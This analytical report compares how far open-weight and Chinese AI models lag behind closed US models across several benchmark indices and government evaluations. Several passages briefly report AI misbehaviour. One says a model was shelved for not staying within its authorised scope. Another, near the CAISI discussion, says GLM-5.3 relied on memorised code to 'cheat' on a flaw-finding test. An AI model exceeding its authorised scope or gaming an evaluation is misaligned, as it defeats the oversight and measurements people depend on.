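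Developers never release some of their models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters. OpenAI's public models therefore understated its position relative to its rivals, whether those rivals were behind OpenAI or ahead of its public models. When Anthropic and Google released their flagships a week before GPT-6.2 Astra in November, no one could tell from the public record how much of their advantage was real.

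Release delays seem to have changed, so they may distort the trend in the measured gap between laboratories. Constant delays would distort only the size of the gap. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models because of legal uncertainty, and Transformer reported that OpenAI had obtained clearance from the US government before releasing GPT-5.6. If the leaders now wait longer to release models than they did in 2024, followers will appear to catch up even if they are not building better models any sooner.

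### What did the successful followers have in common?

Access to chips was not enough to keep laboratories at the same level. In spring 2025, Google led and Meta and Mistral were almost 12 points behind, although all three could buy the same hardware.

The followers that caught up had the money for very large training runs and spent it on them. xAI multiplied its compute between Grok 2 and Grok 3, while Meta fell back after using much less compute for Llama 4 than for its predecessor. But compute cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^26 FLOPs, but it scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Adopting reasoning training early seems to have mattered at least as much as compute. Google had adopted it by December 2024, while Mistral released its first reasoning models in June 2025, nine months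 after o1-preview.

Four laboratories are too few to separate these causes from one another, or from differences in staff and management. The cases do show that a company as rich as Google or Meta can fall far behind and recover. Such a company has the money to try again after a model fails, whereas a smaller one may have already spent what it needed for the next attempt.

Economic theory gives some reason to expect followers to stay close to the leader. A follower that improves its product can take customers from all its rivals, while a leader that does so mostly keeps the customers it already has. But in models of technology races, firms that fall far behind tend to give up.

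Those firms are easy to overlook in the data. Epoch AI's table includes Inflection-1, which the American start-up Inflection AI released in June 2023, and DBRX, which Databricks released in March 2024. Neither has an ECI score or a successor in the table. Amazon's Nova Pro was almost 13 points behind the leader in December 2024, and the table includes no later Amazon model. Some of these companies may have changed their plans rather than failed, but none is counted in the lags measured for 2026.

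The index makes this problem worse, because Epoch AI concentrates on models that could plausibly be at the frontier. A laboratory that falls far behind may stop receiving scores, as seems to have happened to Mistral, whose latest scores are from mid-2025. The average lag of the remaining followers then shrinks without any of them catching up. The record of Google, xAI and Meta is therefore good evidence that a well-funded laboratory can come within a few months of the frontier, but it doesn't show how often laboratories that try will succeed.

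## Open and closed models since 2023: why estimates of the lag differ

Researchers have measured the lag of open-weight models many times since 2023. Although they mostly looked at the same releases, their estimates for the first half of 2026 alone range from about two months to ten because their methods differ. SPAR (2026), an unrefereed project covering 447 models, likewise found that the US lead over China varied nearly fivefold depending on the metric.

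### Sixteen months late, or level with the leader

In 2024, TIME reported an Epoch AI estimate that the best open models were about one year behind closed ones. Its example was Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, some 16 months after OpenAI released the first version of GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, open models took that long to match it.

The 16-month figure is the time open models took to match GPT-4's score on the ECI. That score was unusually hard to beat, since no model of any kind did so for almost a year. Llama 3.1 405B also scored well above GPT-4 on some tests. When Epoch AI ran the science test GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.1 405B got 51 percent right and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 33 percent. Meta's smaller Llama 3 70B, released three months before Llama 3.1 405B, scored 38 percent, so an open model had passed GPT-4 on that test within about 13 months of GPT-4's launch.

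Epoch AI's next comparison, updated in February 2025, measured the gap in scores. OpenAI's o1 beat Microsoft's Phi-4, then the best downloadable model, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and by 29 on a set of hard mathematics problems. Such a gap can close quickly, as R1 showed by cutting it to four points on GPQA Diamond within about five weeks of o1's full release.

In October 2025, Epoch AI published its first estimate of the lag based on the ECI, an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, which it rounded to three in the headline. It plotted the scores of the best open model and the best model overall over time, then measured how many months apart the two lines were at each score. An open model counted as having caught up if its score was not significantly lower. For example, DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126.

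By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The same open model therefore has a lag of 16 months if the lag is the time it took to reach an older level of performance, but no lag if it is the gap to the best closed model on the day of release, with a small difference in score treated as a tie.

The average lag of 3.5 months has a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average gap of 7 points has one of 0 to 14. Missing results made the most recent gap look too large. The best open model with a score in October 2025 was the May version of R1, about ten points behind GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that the true gap was probably smaller, because it had too few results for newer models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The gap was smaller, but not because of gpt-oss-120b, which later scored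 slightly below R1. A July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3, also missing in October, is only about four points below GPT-5 in Epoch AI's table of May 2026.

### How eight points can be four months

Epoch AI measured a lag of four months for January to May 2026, but its average gap of 8 points implies a longer one. At the frontier's usual pace of about 15 points a year, 8 points should take 8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI's lenient rule for ties, which counts an open-weight model as level with the leader unless the leader beats it in more than 95 percent of re-estimates. Each re-estimate uses a random resample of the benchmark results (bootstrapping). For each day of the period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model so far and counted back to the last date on which it was level with the leader under this rule.

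The last day of the period, 28 May, shows how much the estimated lag depends on this rule. The highest-scoring open model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, at 151.6 points, and the overall leader was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4. The table lists some of the models that had led since November. For each one, the last column gives the lag on 28 May if Kimi K2.6 had matched every model before it but not that model.

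| Leading closed model | Release | Points above Kimi K2.6 | Resulting lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 7.8 | 1.1 |

If Kimi K2.6 must score at least as high as an older model to count as having matched it, it has not matched Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is 6.3 months. The gap of 7.8 points converts to 6.2 months at 15 points a year, so the two estimates nearly agree on that day. If a difference of up to three points counts as a tie, Kimi K2.6 has also matched GPT-5.2 Pro, and the lag falls to 3.7 months.

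The averages suggest that Epoch AI's rule for ties allows a difference of about 3 points. At 15 points a year, the average lag of four months equals 5 points, about 3 fewer than the average gap of 8. Epoch AI calculates the gap by simple subtraction, without this allowance. If it also left the allowance out of the lag, the average lag would be six months, close to the 6.4 months that the gap implies.

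Even then, a perfect match would be a coincidence, because the gap depends on how fast the frontier has moved recently. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the frontier gained only about 12 points a year.

The rule for ties also shortens an open model's lag when its score is less certain, because the score then cannot be distinguished from those of a larger number of closed models. Collecting fewer benchmark results would therefore make open models look more up to date. Four months is best understood as the shortest lag that the data do not clearly rule out, and six months as the better central estimate.

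The rise from 3.5 to four months is also weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Four months is well inside the interval of the earlier estimate. The averages are also weighted differently: the October 2025 method gives every point on the scale equal weight, while the 2026 method gives every day equal weight. The long wait for an open model to match GPT-4 therefore counts for more in the 2026 average, because it lasted more than a year but covered only a few points on the scale.

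### Why the Chinese lag came out twice as long

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lagged by a mean of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and that open-weight models lagged by 3.5 months over almost the same period. The estimates differ even though the two groups of models overlap heavily.

Part of the difference comes from Meta, whose models were open but not Chinese. A 2026 study of many separate benchmarks, described below, calculated the lag for all open models and then for Chinese models alone. The Chinese lag was notably longer until Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and the two have been basically the same since.

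The rest of the difference probably comes from the method. The estimate for Chinese models treats scores as equal only if they are within one point, a much stricter rule than statistical significance. It also averages over days, so the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 raises the mean. The two averages therefore do not show that Chinese laboratories were twice as far behind as open-weight developers in general.

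When the Chinese data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. In the May 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 on 27 January, more than nine months after o3's public release. Epoch AI's list of its work on open models runs to the end of October 2026. It contains no newer estimate of the overall lag, only the later figures for cyber capabilities and furniture assembly.

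### A clock for every score

The 2026 study measures lags separately on 17 benchmarks instead of using a common scale. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model reaching it and the first open model doing so. If the same two models determine the lag at several thresholds on one benchmark, the study counts that lag once. This gives about 110 lags, each dated to the release of the open model.

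The 50 percent threshold on GPQA Diamond shows how one of these lags is measured. In the results that Epoch AI published in February 2025, GPT-4o, released in May 2024, fell just short with 49 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June 2024, was the first closed model to pass, with 56 percent. Llama 3.1 405B, released on 23 July, was the first open model to pass, with 51 percent, so the lag was 33 days, or 1.1 months.

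If GPT-4o had scored one percentage point higher, the lag would have been measured from 13 May and would have more than doubled, to 2.3 months. If Llama 3.1 405B had scored two points lower, the lag would have lasted until the next strong open model. The standard errors of these scores are between 2.5 and 3.1 points, so either could easily have happened. A single crossing is therefore weak evidence of the lag, and the study relies on the average of many.

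Its method tends to give longer lags than comparing a new model with the closest older one, even on the same scale. For example, before Kimi K2.6 was released in April 2026, no open model had reached 150 points on the ECI, the level of GPT-5. Measured at 150 points, the lag would be 8.4 months. But Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and the first closed model above that score was only 5.0 months old. The longer figure measures how long only closed models had reached a given level, which defenders against misuse need to know. Someone choosing a model will care more about the shorter one, which measures how old the newest open model's abilities are.

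The study found that open models were four to six months behind closed models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private benchmarks, whose questions the organisers try to keep from developers. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when R1 came out, and has since grown on both kinds of benchmark.

### Do open models train for the public tests?

The simplest explanation for the longer lag on private benchmarks is that open-model developers prepare for public benchmarks more than closed-model developers do. They may fail to remove test questions from their training data, or keep adjusting a model until its scores on well-known tests go up. Such a model would look newer on the tests its developer knew than on others. Epoch AI suspects that this affects its own index.

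SPAR's results seem to contradict this. It compared the scores that laboratories reported with independent results for the same models. The laboratories' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, and this gap did not differ significantly between US and Chinese developers. But this comparison mainly tests whether developers report honestly and use favorable settings. If a model was trained on the questions of a public test, an independent evaluator who runs that test will also get the inflated score.

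A bigger difficulty is that the private and public tests measure different abilities. The eight private benchmarks include METR's long tasks, unfamiliar machine-learning problems, research-level mathematics and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. The nine public ones include older tests of school mathematics and general knowledge. Open models might be further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks even if nobody had trained for a test. The study also sorted its benchmarks by skill and found the longest lag in reasoning, but all three reasoning benchmarks were private, so this result could not separate the effect of the skill from the effect of keeping the tests private.

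Several other problems could make the private lag look longer than it is:

- **Poorly served models.** METR is not alone in running open models through outside providers, whose faults can lower the scores. Epoch AI and the study's own team do so too, because they do not want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer's own servers. Public questions need no such protection.
- **Missing evaluations.** When the study appeared, METR had tested no Chinese model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking. If an untested open model could already have passed a threshold, the clock runs too long. Missing closed models have the opposite effect.
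- **Access to private questions.** OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath, which supplies two of the eight private benchmarks. The questions of ARC-AGI have also passed through the servers of closed developers during testing. If either helped closed models, they started the clocks too early.

Luck affects both public and private tests, but it may favor closed models because evaluators usually test more of them. Suppose three closed models and one open model all have a true score of 48 percent on a test with a standard error of 3 points. Each has about a 25 percent chance of scoring 50 or more. The chance that at least one of the three closed models does so is 58 percent, so the measured lag will often begin before the open model, though equally good, reaches 50.

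The decisions about which lags to count are another weak point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have crossed each threshold earlier, and the study excluded the lag if so. The authors reviewed these judgements and overruled some, always to include a lag that Claude had rejected. They published the reasons with the data so that others can check them. Decisions made separately by two people who hadn't seen the resulting lags would be more convincing than those of one AI model, particularly one from a closed developer.

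Preparation for public tests probably explains some of the difference of about four months, but not all of it. It also can't easily explain why the lag has grown, because the lag grew on both public and private benchmarks, and the two sets don't overlap. If open developers had only become better at preparing, the lag would have grown on private benchmarks but stayed flat or shrunk on public ones.

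Keeping test questions secret also gives only partial protection, because developers can still train on similar tasks. The study therefore suggests that the lag in everyday work is even longer, since closed laboratories have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models, but it offers no data for this.

In a cleaner experiment, evaluators would write one large set of similar questions, publish a random half, and keep the other half secret. After a year, they would run open and closed models on both halves using the same reliable servers. If open models gained more from the published half than closed ones did, training for the test would be the only likely reason.

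### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The ECI can be used to partly check the claim that the lag has grown since January 2025. The table applies the next-above rule to open models that scored higher than all earlier open models, using Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Open-weight model | Release | Next closed model above it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 |
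| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | o1-mini | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, May version | May 2025 | o1 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | o3 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | GPT-5 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 |

The average lag is just under two months for the first three models and over five months for the other five. This agrees with the threshold study, but the two results are not independent because they use many of the same benchmark results. Small differences in score can also change an individual model's lag considerably. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored less than a point below o3, and one more point would have cut its lag from 7.5 months to under four.

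yaroslavvb's figures for the Artificial Analysis index tell the opposite story. There, the lag was longest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by June 2026. The peak belongs to DeepSeek-V3, which on that index only matched Claude 3 Opus from the previous winter. On the ECI, the same model was 3.4 months behind by the same rule. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, used an equally weighted average of four benchmarks and found that DeepSeek-V3 had matched GPT-4o, which was seven and a half months old.

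The ECI is probably the better guide to 2024. yaroslavvb applied the 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index to every model, including old ones. Its tests are hard enough to separate 2026 models, so early models score near the bottom, where small differences can change their order. One weak model from early 2024 ranked implausibly high, so yaroslavvb left it out. The recent figures don't have this problem, but the fall in the lag since 2024 is measured from the least reliable part of the record.

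For the newest models, the choice of tests affects the estimated lag more than the age of the index does. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has the shortest lag recorded on the Artificial Analysis index, at 2.2 months, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put it about eight months behind. Epoch AI had no ECI score for the model in May, so its average lag of four months leaves out a model that might have shortened it.

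The lag in cyber capabilities has shrunk. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten. Epoch AI's estimate in October 2026 was six to seven months, but it used different tests, so it does not show that the lag has grown again.

Estimates of how the lag has changed depend as much on the starting date as on the measure used. The lag has shrunk a great deal since May 2024, when open models had only just matched GPT-4 after 14 months, but it has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 made it exceptionally short. A straight line drawn from May 2024 to R1 would have forecast a lag of zero within weeks.

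### The estimates side by side

The table lists the main estimates and what each one compares. Only estimates made with the same method can show a trend, so a difference between rows is not evidence that the lag has changed.

| What is compared | Yardstick | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B and the first GPT-4, Epoch AI in TIME | Time until an open model matched GPT-4 | March 2023 to July 2024 | About 16 months |
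| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over scores, ties count as matched | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days, ties count as matched | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days, higher score required | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| Chinese and US models, Epoch AI | ECI, averaged over days, within one point counts as matched | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
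| Open and closed models, threshold study | Nine public benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models, threshold study | Eight private benchmarks | First half of 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, next model above | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Open and closed models, AISI in The Decoder | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
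| Open and closed models, Epoch AI | Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 and closed models, Epoch AI | Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

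## Government tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and reported that it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old at the time. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran its own tests and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI (2026) published these results on 1 May and a similar assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July.

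### How CAISI tests a model

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro worked as follows:

1. CAISI committed itself in advance to a set of benchmarks, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It reported scores on nine, in five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.
2. It ran V4 Pro on cloud servers under its own control, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for faults, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond.
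3. It gave all models the same token budgets and the same agent software, which lets a model run commands and see the results.
4. It combined the results into one score per model. Each domain had equal weight, and so did each benchmark within a domain.

Running the weights itself spared CAISI the faulty outside providers that may have lowered open models' scores in other studies.

CAISI describes two of the nine benchmarks as held out. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests then check the new version. The other is the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles that a few outside companies may have seen.

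To combine the results, CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory than Epoch AI does. It treats each task, rather than each benchmark, as an exam question, and it gives all tasks the same slope:

P(success) = σ(θ − δ)

With θ for the model's capability and δ for the task's difficulty, the odds of success, P / (1 − P), are e^(θ − δ). When we divide one model's odds by another's, the difficulty cancels out, so the stronger model has the same advantage in odds on every task, easy or hard. CAISI stretches the scale so that 400 points correspond to a factor of ten:

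ratio of odds = 10^(difference in points / 400)

### What is a difference of 460 points?

GPT-5.5, then the best public US model in CAISI's comparison, scored 1260. Opus 4.6 scored 999, V4 Pro 800, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, 749. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means that its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). The margins of error on the two scores, 28 points each, allow for a factor of roughly 11 to 18. Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds.

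What this means in percentages depends on how hard the task is for V4 Pro.

| V4 Pro's chance of success | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

On easy tasks, a 14-fold advantage in odds is almost invisible.

None of the harder benchmarks shows an advantage that large in its overall score. The biggest is in hacking, where GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent of the tasks and V4 Pro solved 32 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about five times as high. This is probably because every benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. Suppose both models always solve one third of the tasks and never solve another third. On the remaining third, V4 Pro succeeds 50 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 succeeds 93 percent of the time. Their overall scores would be 50 and 64 percent, less than a twofold difference in odds, even though GPT-5.5 has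 a 14-fold advantage in odds on the remaining third. Outsiders would need the results for each task to check whether this explains the whole difference.

More than half of the 460 points lie between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which came out less than three months apart. V4 Pro's gap to the frontier in points therefore grew sharply just before its release, although its lag in time did not.

### Where do the eight months come from?

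| Domain | Benchmark | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench, held out | 44% | 60% | 78% |
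| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, held out | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three competition mathematics sets, but its combined score was 199 points lower. Its lag comes almost entirely from the last three rows.

In a simple average using CAISI's weights, GPT-5.5 scores 83 percent and V4 Pro 63 percent. Cyber accounts for 39 percent of this 20-point difference, abstract reasoning for 33 percent, software engineering for about 20 percent, natural sciences for about 6 percent and mathematics for 2 percent. These shares are approximate because CAISI's own calculation uses 16 benchmarks, including older ones that are not in the table.

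Cyber and abstract reasoning each have only one benchmark in the table, but together they have 40 percent of the weight and produce 72 percent of the difference. V4 Pro's cyber score is also partly an estimate. CAISI tested V4 Pro on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest. If the true score were ten points higher, V4 Pro's average would rise by two points, which would close a tenth of the gap to GPT-5.5 and more than a quarter of the gap to Opus 4.6.

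The mathematics and science tests in CAISI's table support DeepSeek's claim of two months only weakly, because they hardly distinguish between models. The mathematics scores are all close to 100 percent. Scores on FrontierScience, which includes olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, are further from the maximum, but GPT-5.4 mini scored 74 percent, the same as V4 Pro and slightly more than Opus 4.6. V4 Pro may be as good at science as Opus 4.6, but a much older model might also have scored 74 percent. V4 Pro is clearly behind on the tests that do separate the models.

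V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 34 on PortBench, which is not. DeepSeek could have prepared for the public test, which would help explain the difference, but V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. Another possible explanation is that PortBench requires a different skill, since porting a whole program is a longer job than fixing one reported fault. Results for two American models in CAISI's July tests support this second explanation, as Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified but trailed it by 17 on PortBench.

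### GLM-5.2: six months overall, four in cyber

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it on 16 June. Overall, it was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On a separate scale that CAISI fitted only to the cyber results, it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of about four months.

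The lag in cyber could be shorter even though cyber contributed the most to V4 Pro's deficit, because the frontier had just advanced very quickly in this domain. Between February and April, the best score on the hacking challenges in CAISI's tables rose from Opus 4.6's 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 71 percent. GLM-5.2 solved 39 percent, which put it 32 points behind GPT-5.5 but only 7 points behind Opus 4.6, a model just four months older than GLM-5.2.

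CAISI changed its tests between May and July, so the fall in the overall lag from eight months to six does not show that Chinese developers were catching up. The July assessment drops the abstract reasoning domain, including ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. It adds ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but CAISI had no ExploitBench result for V4 Pro.

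The two Chinese models scored very close to each other on the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gives scores for both. GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on SWE-bench Verified and V4 Pro 74 percent. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and V4 Pro 44 percent, well within the margin of error. The largest difference, seven points in GLM-5.2's favor, is on the hacking challenges, where V4 Pro's score is partly an estimate. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2, which came out four months later. If it had matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5 too, GLM-5.2's estimated lag would have been ten months. Small differences in scores, or a change in the set of tests, can therefore move CAISI's estimate by several months.

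### Is CAISI a fair judge?

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates", according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It argues that CAISI's chart shows the US pulling away from China, while the Artificial Analysis index shows a roughly constant gap.

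CAISI concludes only that the US tends to lead by roughly eight months, whereas The Decoder read the chart as showing a growing lead. Still, critics have good reason to ask who chose the tests. Committing to the tests in advance prevents CAISI from dropping a benchmark after seeing an unwelcome result, but not from choosing domains in which it already expects Chinese models to do badly. CAISI had a good idea of where DeepSeek was weak, because the 2025 evaluation had found the largest American leads in software engineering and cyber, and only small ones in science questions and mathematics.

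The choice of domains is defensible on other grounds, since hacking and programming are among the abilities that matter most to governments and companies. The equal weights are harder to defend, because there is no particular reason to count a set of abstract puzzles as much as three mathematics competitions combined, or as much as all the software tests.

Outsiders also can't inspect PortBench or run it themselves, but publishing it would let developers train on it. Irregular, a security research firm, found an example of this danger when it planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some runs it gave the model an early clue, and in others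 it only confirmed what the model had already found. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem is not specific to Chinese developers, and cutting off internet access does not solve it. A private test written from scratch, with an independent auditor who could see the questions, would address both concerns.

Several details count against deliberate bias by CAISI. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, although the 2025 evaluation had presented American models as the better value. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommended, and GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 potentially harder to hijack with malicious instructions than other Chinese open-weight models.

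CAISI ran its cyber tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with the developers' external safeguards switched off, to measure the most the models could do. This makes the comparison less favorable to open models than one using the public versions, which block some requests. For an ordinary user who wants help with hacking, the lag could therefore be shorter than the one CAISI measured.

The best evidence for CAISI's findings comes from Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who has no reason to flatter the United States. Yu told China Daily that Chinese models are broadly comparable with the leading foreign ones in basic capabilities, but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use. This is much the same pattern as in CAISI's table, so it supports the ranking of V4 Pro's strengths and weaknesses. It does not support the eight-month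 figure, which depends on the weights.

### How much do developers overstate their scores?

V4 Pro lagged by two months according to DeepSeek's results and by eight according to CAISI's. Most of the difference comes from which tests each side chose. DeepSeek's report did not include PortBench, the hacking challenges or the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have invented any numbers, since CAISI got the same result on the one benchmark it used as a check.

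SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) estimates a five-point difference between developers' own scores and independent ones, based on 194 pairs of scores (95 percent interval 3.5 to 6.6 points). This is a separate problem because each pair compares scores for the same model on the same benchmark. The pairs cover only 15 benchmarks, so SPAR could easily have missed a modest difference between US and Chinese developers.

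If every developer adds five points to its model's score, the order of the models and the lag stay the same. The error matters when an analyst compares one developer's own score with an independent score for its rival. With CAISI's weights, Opus 4.6's average on the nine benchmarks is less than eight points above V4 Pro's. Adding five points to V4 Pro's average alone would remove about two-thirds of that difference.

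Some of the five points may not be exaggeration. CAISI warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its instructions to the model, its agent software and its limit on tokens. Z.ai's prompt alone changed mathematics scores by 5 to 10 percent. Developers know which setups work best for their own models, so an independent evaluator who uses a standard setup may understate what those models can do.

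Differences in setup are less likely to explain the gap between Z.ai's claim about coding and CAISI's results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 when the models use a similar number of tokens. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 61 percent on PortBench, compared with 75 and 42 percent for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 scored below even Opus 4.6 on both. CAISI did agree that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding.

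### How can a gap of 3 percent be a lag of eight months?

Stanford's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap between the best US and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to China Daily. In March, the best US model was 2.7 percent ahead, and US and Chinese models had traded the top ranking several times since early 2025. Zhang Yaqin, an AI researcher at Tsinghua University, estimated that Chinese models were two to three months behind. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper and has as much interest in reporting a small gap as the US Commerce Department has in reporting a large one.

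The 2.7 percent and eight-month figures can both be right, because the percentage gap depends on which benchmarks are averaged. In CAISI's own results, V4 Pro averages 94.8 percent on the three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA Diamond, and GPT-5.5 averages 97.8 percent, so V4 Pro is 3 percent behind. Across all nine benchmarks, weighted equally, the averages are 72 and 87 percent, so it is 17 percent behind.

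The gap is small on mathematics and GPQA Diamond because these tests are nearly saturated. The best models already solve almost everything, so scores can rise only slowly, however fast the models improve. If the frontier's score rose from 93.4 to 96 percent in eight months, a follower that scored 93.4 percent at the end of that period would be eight months behind, but its score would be only 2.7 percent lower. On a saturated test, random error can also be larger than the difference between two generations of models. GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond in July, although Opus 4.8 was better on nearly every harder test.

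Rankings based on users' votes can hide a lag in a different way. Users see two answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The votes are then converted into ratings, often on a scale like CAISI's, where 400 points correspond to tenfold odds. If the leading model has a rating of 1,500, a follower 2.7 percent behind is about 40 points lower, and users would prefer the leader's answer only 56 percent of the time. But if the best rating rises by 5 points a month, those 40 points represent eight months of progress.

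Votes also measure something different from PortBench. Both models can answer many everyday requests well, so users choose between those answers by style or length. Few users will ask two models to port a whole program and then run hundreds of tests on the results. A small gap in votes is good evidence that a follower's model will satisfy most users, but little evidence of when the follower's models will be able to do the longest and hardest jobs.

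Each measurement covers only the tasks tested, so a small percentage gap is not enough to conclude that China has caught up, nor is the eight-month gap enough to conclude that Chinese models are worse for everyday work.

### Cyber capabilities alone

Comparing evaluators within a single domain avoids having to decide how to weight different domains. Cyber is the best domain for this because several organisations have tested the same open-weight models.

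AISI's 70 short tasks cover areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. They range from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that would challenge experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. One of AISI's simulated networks, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

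| Model | Evaluator and test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | AISI, short tasks | 5 |
| V4 Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | More than 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber benchmarks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Irregular, offensive security benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported in the press | About 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI, cyber version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |

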